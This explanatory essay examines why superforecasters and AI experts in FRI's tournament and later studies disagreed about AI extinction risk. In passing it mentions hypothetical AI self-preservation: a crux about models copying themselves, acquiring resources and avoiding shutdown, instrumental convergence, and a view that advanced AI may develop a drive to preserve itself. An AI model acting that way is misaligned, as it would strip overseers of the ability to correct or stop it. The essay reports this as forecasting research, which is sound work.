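In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, FRI reports "little or no separation" between superforecasters and experts on three AI benchmarks for 2030. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether an AI can answer questions about long passages of text. Near-term questions like these should have revealed differences between people who thought AI was overhyped and people who thought forecasters kept underestimating it, because the first group would presumably expect slower progress on standard tests.

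Views on AI varied among both superforecasters and experts, so comparing those two groups might hide a difference between more and less worried participants. FRI therefore also compared the third of participants who forecast the most AI risk with the third who forecast the least. Karger told Rodriguez that these two sets gave similar median forecasts on the short-range questions. Karger and colleagues likewise found that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

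The superforecasters and experts differed on some questions, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was about $65 million, a difference of less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for extinction.

Benchmarks may also be a poor way to detect disagreement. Scores can't exceed 100%, so two people who expect very different rates of progress may both forecast a score near the top. They can also agree on the score but disagree about what it means, as McCluskey suspected. Karger added that it is hard to tell near the start of a curve whether progress will stay flat or grow exponentially, so people with opposite expectations for 2100 could make the same forecast for 2030.

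Even so, the agreement makes it difficult to attribute the gap to different interpretations of recent AI progress. If one participant had relied heavily on past hype and another on the surprising results in mathematics, their forecasts for the next few years should have differed at least somewhat. Participants may have used those comparisons only for distant questions, where less evidence constrained them. Or they may have formed a view about AI risk first and then chosen the history that supported it. Karger and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, in which people looked for confirming evidence more freely as the risk of being proved wrong became more remote.

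Agreement was no guarantee of accuracy, since both groups later turned out to have underestimated AI progress.

### Participants who predicted others' forecasts well

Some participants were much better than others at predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards. Hadshar compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with the group as a whole. These are the medians for 2100:

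| Participants | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring experts and superforecasters gave lower forecasts, and the two groups were closer to each other. Among these top scorers, the experts' median was 1.6 times the superforecasters' median for catastrophe and 2.7 times for extinction. For AI catastrophe by 2050, the two medians were almost the same, at 0.5% and 0.46%.

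Differences over whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe seem to have mattered more among superforecasters than between the two full groups. The best-scoring superforecasters thought catastrophe was only slightly less likely than other superforecasters did, but their median forecast for extinction was less than a quarter as high. They apparently thought an AI disaster would almost always leave survivors. Superforecasters may therefore have differed in how much weight they gave the comparison with remote peoples.

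Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but this doesn't show that better forecasters saw less danger. FRI has some evidence that people who are good at this also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that is true for forecasts about 2100. FRI also warns that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they knew one another's views.

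The scoring may also have favoured people with low forecasts. Suppose one participant believes the chance of AI extinction is 0.1%, another believes it is 20%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees. The actual medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. The first participant misses them by about 0.3 and 2.9 percentage points, and the second by about 20 and 17. Both wrongly assumed that others shared their view, but if misses were scored in percentage points, the second would be penalised far more.

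Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. That error would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

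## Why did the two groups not persuade each other?

Superforecasters and AI experts gave very different forecasts of AI extinction before they met, and months of discussion moved them only a little. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger compared the forecasts that participants made privately at the start with their final ones. These are the medians for 2100:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
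|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts halved in percentage points, but the ratio between them fell by only about a third. Karger, who rounded the ratio to ten both before and after, thought the groups hadn't converged much.

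The narrowing of the gap between the two groups doesn't look like mutual persuasion either. If the superforecasters had learned from the experts, their median should have risen, but it fell slightly. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. Karger thought the superforecasters might have persuaded the experts, or the experts might have been reassured by the news, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. We can't tell which from the first and last medians.

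In a statistical test, the narrowing had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a narrowing this large less than one time in twenty. But the test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and teammates had spent months reading one another's arguments, so 30 of their forecasts contain less information than 30 independent ones would. Karger put little weight on the result and called persuasion across the tournament "largely a wash".

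The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly didn't.

### Why the lack of movement is puzzling

When two careful people with the same information reach different answers, each has some reason to suspect that they have missed something. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior and update it correctly on what they learn. If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither person explains their reasons. The tournament's participants could read one another's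 forecasts and millions of words explaining them.

To move from a probability of 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have needed evidence that was about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100 as if it isn't. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, because 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262 and 3% is odds of about 1 to 32.

That is a fairly modest amount of evidence. Three independent pieces would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that was not. But arguments in a debate are seldom independent, and a forecaster should count each piece of evidence only once. A superforecaster who had already taken into account that many AI experts were worried would learn little from meeting another.

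Deferring even slightly to the experts would also have raised the superforecasters' forecasts. If a superforecaster at 0.38% thought there was one chance in ten that the experts' 3% was the better number, averaging the two with those weights would give 0.64%. The superforecasters' median fell instead, which suggests that most of them gave the experts' opinion very little weight or had already taken it into account.

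But Aumann's result depends on a shared prior. People who start from different priors can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. A forecaster's prior for AI extinction may depend heavily on which reference class they choose.

### No agreed way to choose a reference class

People who discuss forecasting use the term "reference class tennis" for an argument in which each side answers the other's comparison with a different one, and they have no rule for deciding which comparison is better. For example, one forecaster might point out that dozens of inventions once looked threatening and none ended humanity. Another might reply that about half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. The first could object that AI is a product, not a species, and the second could reply that no earlier invention could make plans.

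Yudkowsky criticized this use of the outside view in a 2010 blog post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted that past cases are a good guide when the new case closely resembles them, as when students predict how long their work will take. But AI differs from every proposed precedent in ways that might matter. Someone who insists on one reference class and refuses to discuss those differences ends the conversation without answering the other person's argument.

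Defenders of the outside view can reply that a reference class is only a starting point. Following Tetlock's advice, a forecaster who starts with harmless inventions should then ask how AI differs from them. This answers the charge that the outside view forbids discussion well, but it doesn't tell forecasters which reference class to start with. The reference classes that Freitas-Groff surveyed supported probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. To reach 3%, a forecaster who starts at the bottom of that range needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 300, while one who starts at the top needs evidence with a ratio of between six and seven in the opposite direction.

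Karger described one exchange that stalled over what counts as evidence. An expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster objected that the expert was deferring to "one random philosopher's beliefs".

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three ways to convince a sceptic: induction, deduction and subjective probability. Induction means arguing from past cases, and the participants had no agreed set of cases. Deduction means working from an accepted theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path, and nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. That leaves subjective probability, which is a personal judgment that the other side can reject, as the superforecaster did with Ord's.

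Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, far above both groups. When the tournament's results came out, he could consider them and report whatever still seemed true to him, or he could defer to them, as he would want people who reject expert opinion on vaccines to defer to experts. He settled on 20% to 25%, a change that corresponds to evidence against extinction with a likelihood ratio of between 1.5 and 2.

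Alexander was reluctant to defer to the sceptics mainly because their arguments seemed weak in McCluskey's account of the discussions. So a debate can make people less willing to defer. Readers may give a respected group's number some weight when they see it alone, but once they see the reasons behind it, they can reject specific claims.

### Confirming evidence and distant feedback

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Participants had more reason to look for evidence against their own views when forecasting 2024 than when forecasting 2100, because they might have to admit a mistake about 2024 within two years.

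Even if humanity is still here in 2100, its survival will be almost no evidence in favour of the superforecasters. A forecaster who said 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance, and one who said 3% gave it a 97% chance. The first probability is only about 1.03 times the second.

The organisers had anticipated part of this problem. In their March 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues warned that existential risk is a field with "slow accuracy feedback". Reciprocal scoring gave participants quicker feedback, but only about what other people thought. FRI also paid prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. On the questions about 2100, participants could therefore earn money for persuading others, but not for changing their own minds.

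In support, Karger and colleagues note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who think most others roughly agree with them have less reason to reconsider.

Both findings have other possible explanations. An unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities should give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and high ones for 2100. Strong believers may have overestimated others' forecasts because they expected good arguments to persuade people.

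Sceptics could have been equally selective, but this would be harder to see. Even the lowest forecasts are less than 0.4 percentage points below the superforecasters' median, so extreme scepticism is easy to miss unless researchers compare forecasts as ratios.

### Too many questions and too little conversation

Participants had simpler complaints about the tournament itself. McCluskey, in the account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey wanted to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, and when AGI would become dangerous if its goals differed from people's.

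The work was also slow. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the details. Other people's notes seemed hasty and were hard to follow. The participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

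Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation, but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament, they wanted to set up calls to dig into the disagreements. For a biology expert, the tournament's rules on hazardous information made it harder to explain to superforecasters why engineered pathogens were so worrying.

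Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that the format may not have suited the goal. FRI didn't bring participants together in person, require them to spend two hours on a video call, or have anyone help two participants who were stuck find out why.

Many participants also dropped out. A reader of FRI's report gives drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which means that about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, a ratio of almost two to one. If the AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, only about 16 of the original 32 remained to make their case.

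Drop-out may also have made the groups look more stubborn than they were. The final medians for AI extinction cover 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so they must include some people who left before the end. Those people missed the later arguments, and their early forecasts would have kept the medians closer to their initial values.

These problems probably reduced persuasion, but they can't easily explain most of the failure to persuade. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds. The participant who had blamed fading effort added that other causes were stronger. Narrowing the debate didn't solve the problem either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a 2023 follow-up about AI alone, found that resolving the best short-term crux would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of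 roughly 20.

### Who joined, and how they met

FRI's recruiting may have attracted experts who were already worried. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers were more likely than most AI researchers to have thought about extinction. The call asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. It also said teams would write explanations to persuade others, so people who enjoy arguing for a position may have been especially likely to apply.

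A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement suggested that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Superforecasters already thought of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending several months on one was a strange choice for an AI researcher. The reader saw the experts' high drop-out rate as a sign that many had second thoughts. To test the idea, FRI could recruit academics in unrelated fields who would have to commit as much time. If they also gave high forecasts, the experts' forecasts might reflect the kind of person who joins such a project more than their knowledge of AI.

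Karger pointed to selection in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have preferred to spend 50 hours reducing the danger rather than forecasting it. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and that they would rather do things like crossword puzzles. If many people stayed away for these reasons, the gap between superforecasters and experts in general is larger than the one the tournament found.

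Selection can greatly affect a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people who attended an event at Harvard with AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The researchers' median was 5%. Part of the difference probably came from who chose to attend, though the wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

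The tournament's AI experts forecast 3%, much closer to the researchers' figure than to the Harvard audience's. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' question included disempowerment and had no deadline, but it gives little reason to think that FRI had recruited an exceptionally alarmed group. Karger worried less about selection among the experts because their forecasts resembled those in earlier surveys.

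Selection explains why the groups started apart better than why they stayed apart. People who had worked on AI risk for years may already have heard the objections, so the debate would have given them little new evidence, while superforecasters who were new to the subject had more to learn. If so, the superforecasters should have changed their forecasts more than the experts did, but the experts changed theirs more.

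Group loyalty could have kept participants from changing their minds. They had debated within their own groups before meeting the other side, so each group had time to settle on a position. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. But the participant who wanted smaller teams had felt almost no connection to teammates. Both could be right, because someone can identify with superforecasters in general without feeling close to their teammates.

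Taking a position publicly may matter more than loyalty. People find it easier to change their minds if they haven't committed themselves in front of others and can do it in private. In the Delphi method, an older way of combining expert opinion, people give their judgments anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise. The XPT borrowed from this method but didn't guarantee anonymity after the first stage. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of FRI's paper, quotes the journal version as suggesting that the next tournament keep judgments anonymous throughout.

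### Did participants know enough about AI?

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But FRI's sample included published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so he may not have been on a team with them.

McCluskey remembered one success, with a teammate who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other, similar doubts that never came up.

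A sceptical participant made nearly the same complaint about the other camp, saying that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their arguments.

Later evidence gives both complaints some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, about concepts from machine learning and AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit that figure.) A third had never heard of, or knew only the name of, the alignment problem, which is the problem of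 getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. AI safety researchers knew them well but were less familiar with some of the harder ideas in machine learning. So each camp in the tournament may have been right that the other was missing something.

It is less clear that learning the concepts would change anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, so their concern may have come first. The sample is also small and may not be typical. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Fewer than a dozen of them were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

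In Field's survey, the experts' beliefs formed two clusters, which differed in their reference class for AI. People in one thought of AI as similar to other software and tools, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn it off. People in the other saw future AI as more like a species, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

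A forecaster who thinks of AI as a tool will compare it to earlier inventions, while one who thinks of it as a species will look to extinctions such as the mammoth's. Each may find the other's comparisons irrelevant.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Some participants did persuade each other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about exchanges in which one participant pointed out a key fact that another had forgotten, and the other agreed and updated. These are anecdotes, and FRI had too few early forecasts on the short-range questions to measure how often this happened. But these participants used the same comment threads and belonged to the same teams as everyone else, so the format and team loyalty didn't prevent all persuasion. Persuasion seems to have worked best when someone could produce a fact that both sides accepted as relevant, which fits the explanation based on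 reference classes.

It also fits the explanation that Karger and colleagues prefer, because a fact that both sides can check is harder to dismiss. The two explanations are hard to separate because questions without a historical record usually can't be scored for decades either. Extinction from natural causes is an exception, and the groups' agreement about it suggests that a distant deadline alone isn't enough to sustain disagreement. But few participants probably cared much about being right about asteroids, so they had little reason to look for evidence that confirmed their views.

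Unfamiliarity with AI is harder to assess as an explanation. If it had been the main obstacle, people who spent more time on the arguments should have changed their views more, and the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) finding about the most active participants counts against that. But a person can be very active across 59 questions and still learn little about machine learning. Accuracy hasn't settled the matter either, since FRI found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk.

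An experiment that treated teams differently could better distinguish the explanations. FRI put everyone through the same stages, so no team mixed superforecasters and experts from the start, and none stayed anonymous throughout. FRI could also have asked some teams to agree on a list of reference classes, and how much weight to give each, before anyone gave a probability. If those teams had converged and the others hadn't, that would be good evidence that the choice of comparison was preventing agreement. If they couldn't agree on the weights, their reasons would show which beliefs about AI they needed to discuss first.

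## Did later debates and surveys narrow the gap?

In 2023 FRI held a smaller, more intensive debate about AI alone, and the two sides ended it nearly as far apart as they began. By 2026, surveys showed that experts and superforecasters expected similar progress from AI. It is harder to tell whether they still disagree about catastrophe.

### Eight weeks on one subject

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a debate in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed FRI's staff or other participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew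 a lot about AI. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected each to give a forecast above 10%.

FRI responded to complaints about the tournament by giving the two sides more contact. Everyone had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, and FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics read essays on AI risk beforehand and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

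The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' highest final forecast was 2%, and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%.

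The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with eight in the tournament, but FRI had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. The project is therefore better evidence of why people at the two extremes disagree than of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic doubled their forecast only because most other people's were higher. Another realised their forecast must already be too low, because they saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards.

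One concerned participant did lower their forecast of AI catastrophe, from 22.9% to 17.5%, because of a reference class. They had been comparing AI with *Homo sapiens*, and learned that our species' record of wiping out other human species was "substantially less bleak" than they had thought. The change was small, corresponding to evidence against catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

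Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. But a commenter on FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and the omission supports "moderate".

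### How much would an answer help?

FRI also wanted to know whether the groups disagreed about AI in 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising 33. Each participant gave the probability that an event would happen by 2030 and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI could then work out what they would forecast if it didn't.

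From these numbers, FRI calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer, which it called the value of information. It also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer was expected to reduce or increase the disagreement between two people.

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

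| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. FRI combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22.2%. The expected gap once the answer is known is therefore:

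0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is one percentage point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give a gap of 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they took the percentage from their main measure, which uses a logarithmic scale. By either figure, answering the best question they had found would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

The gap is expected to narrow because Yael would become less worried, rather than because Blake and Yael would move toward each other. This would happen if years passed without testers finding the abilities, which is the more likely outcome. If testers did find them, both would become more worried and the gap would widen.

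Most sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Anyone who starts that low has to consider a large increase unlikely. If a person at 0.1% saw more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, their forecast today should already be above 0.1%. So the cruxes were weak partly because the sceptics were so confident to begin with.

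For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the tournament's superforecasters raised their median for extinction by AI to at least 5%. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five particular AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers wouldn't change their forecasts, whatever the researchers decided.

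Economic growth was a poor crux for a different reason. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But only ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely and four saw no effect. Among the concerned participants, Vincent thought that useful AI and dangerous AI would have much in common, while Stella thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Even if everyone agreed that AI would be more like the Industrial Revolution than the internet, they could still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

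These results are fragile because each group had only 11 people, so chance could account for much of the ranking of cruxes. Many of the forecasts were also quick guesses. FRI asked participants how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if AI caused two deadly events by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% when participants had about ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had about an hour.

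### This century or a later one

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. A record of failed AI predictions therefore can't explain why these sceptics gave such low forecasts of catastrophe.

The sceptics doubted that powerful AI would soon take over. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some sceptics drew on the history of driverless cars and expected that many important tasks would still need people. They also thought that AI would take much longer to master physical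 work, and that people might choose not to use it widely. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The groups were closer when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being because of AI.

| When one of these harms occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
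|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians don't add in the way one person's probabilities do.)

Timing explains only part of this. The groups differed by less than a factor of five on the wider range of harms before 2100, so the choice of outcome also matters a great deal. FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Dividing the forecasts of existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that sceptics expected about one such disaster in eight to wipe out humanity or cripple it permanently, while the concerned group expected nearly two in three to do so.

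The argument that some people would always survive seems to have mattered more here than in the tournament, perhaps because FRI had selected people with extreme views. But that argument can't explain the 32-fold difference in forecasts of whether most of humanity would die.

### Precedent and the burden of proof

The 2023 record shows which side used each comparison, which the tournament's team rationales seldom do. The sceptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly. Blake listed earlier alarms that were followed by little harm, including the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Blake admitted that the question of nuclear war was still unsettled.

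Y2K is less reassuring than it looks, because companies and governments spent years repairing their software. It may show that people can prevent a disaster when they take a warning seriously, but this helps the sceptics only if people take the warnings about AI as seriously. Blake did think that "humanity's means and intentions" would matter at least as much as the AI's.

The concerned group started from the extinctions, especially of large mammals, that followed the arrival of humans. This comparison was central to the group's case here, though it barely appears in the tournament's published rationales. Blake objected that species had often died out because they competed for scarce resources, whereas a very intelligent AI could find plenty of energy elsewhere in the universe. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that an AI would need the Earth's resources most before it had expanded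 to other planets.

Kim and Xander also debated whether AI could speed up its own development. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that many technologies have helped to improve themselves without setting off explosive growth. Books spread the knowledge needed to print more books, trucks carried parts for other trucks, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips. Kim also argued that AI companies could already hire many more clever people but had decided it wasn't worth the cost.

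Xander answered that those technologies had not removed the main limit on growth, the number of people available to invent things. AI could remove that limit, because a company can build a data centre much faster than parents can raise a child. AI researchers might also cost far less than human ones. Dean, another sceptic, replied that data centres take a lot of time and money to build. Kim still thought that Google could afford more researchers and must not expect a high enough return from them.

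This argument was more productive than swapping one reference class for another, because both sides discussed what had limited earlier technologies and whether the same thing would limit AI. That leaves questions someone could investigate, such as how much faster AI research would go with ten times as many researchers.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

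Teshi, a concerned participant, described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If each group lists four steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 94%. Each method is sound only if the listed steps really are necessary, and a forecaster can easily overlook another way for the future to go well or badly.

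Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also discussed this issue, and one suggested that the concerned group used long theoretical arguments because it had to explain why the future would break with the past. Sceptics, on this view, can point out that nobody has ever built AGI, or a cheap and easily copied technology that killed more than a million people.

Another reader accepted this but thought it did little to help the concerned group, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, the reader added, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. This is a reasonable starting point, but it also relies on a reference class. Nobody in the discussion had counted how often such arguments failed, or how often people had wrongly expected things to stay much the same.

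Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement came from general views about evidence, not just views about AI. One commenter doubted that the difference was general, suggesting that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Testing this would require a similar debate on another subject, which Rosenberg and colleagues list among their ideas for future research.

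### Larger panels

FRI has since started a regular survey with many more people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. FRI also asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions.

The panel's experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on the timing of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the tournament, which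 defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' date had been 14 years later than the experts'.

Participants in the same survey also compared AI with past technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's effect by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The superforecasters' figures were 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

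Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rating on the ten-point scale rose by 0.39, to 7.89, while the experts' rose by 0.20, to 8.06. The two groups have similar views about which historical changes AI will resemble in size. But the scale measures how much a technology changes society, not whether the change is harmful, so agreement on it doesn't imply agreement about risk.

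FRI asked about risk in its next survey, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, which fall between those of the tournament's two groups for all three dates:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
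| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Both definitions use the same death toll, but the causes they count may differ slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's question as one about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", whereas the tournament also counted deaths that AI caused indirectly. A narrower definition would lower the forecasts somewhat.

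FRI recruited the new panel from a wider range of people than the tournament's 30 AI experts, so the lower figures don't show that experts became less worried. If the new panel better represents expert opinion in general, the gap between experts and superforecasters may be smaller than the tournament suggested.

It is uncertain whether superforecasters and experts still disagree about AI catastrophe, because the institute's account of the survey gives only the experts' medians for it. The account gives both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and experts at 62%. Superforecasters clearly expect some harm from AI, but accidents that kill 50 people have many more precedents than a catastrophe that kills 800 million.

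The experts' forecasts also depended on how fast AI improves. Their median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Superforecasters who have come to expect faster progress should have raised their forecasts of catastrophe too, if they see the same connection between progress and danger. But they may not see that connection, given that the sceptics of 2023 were as sure as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, and still thought it very unlikely to end humanity by 2100.

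## Which comparisons can be checked against outcomes so far?

The forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, but the tournament also asked about 2024 and 2025. The answers to those questions, and what AI has done since, are evidence for or against several of the comparisons. This evidence is mostly about how capable AI becomes, with very little about whether it kills people.

### The first 38 answers

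In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a study of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. FRI scored participants' forecasts against the outcomes and expressed the differences in standard deviations of individual scores.

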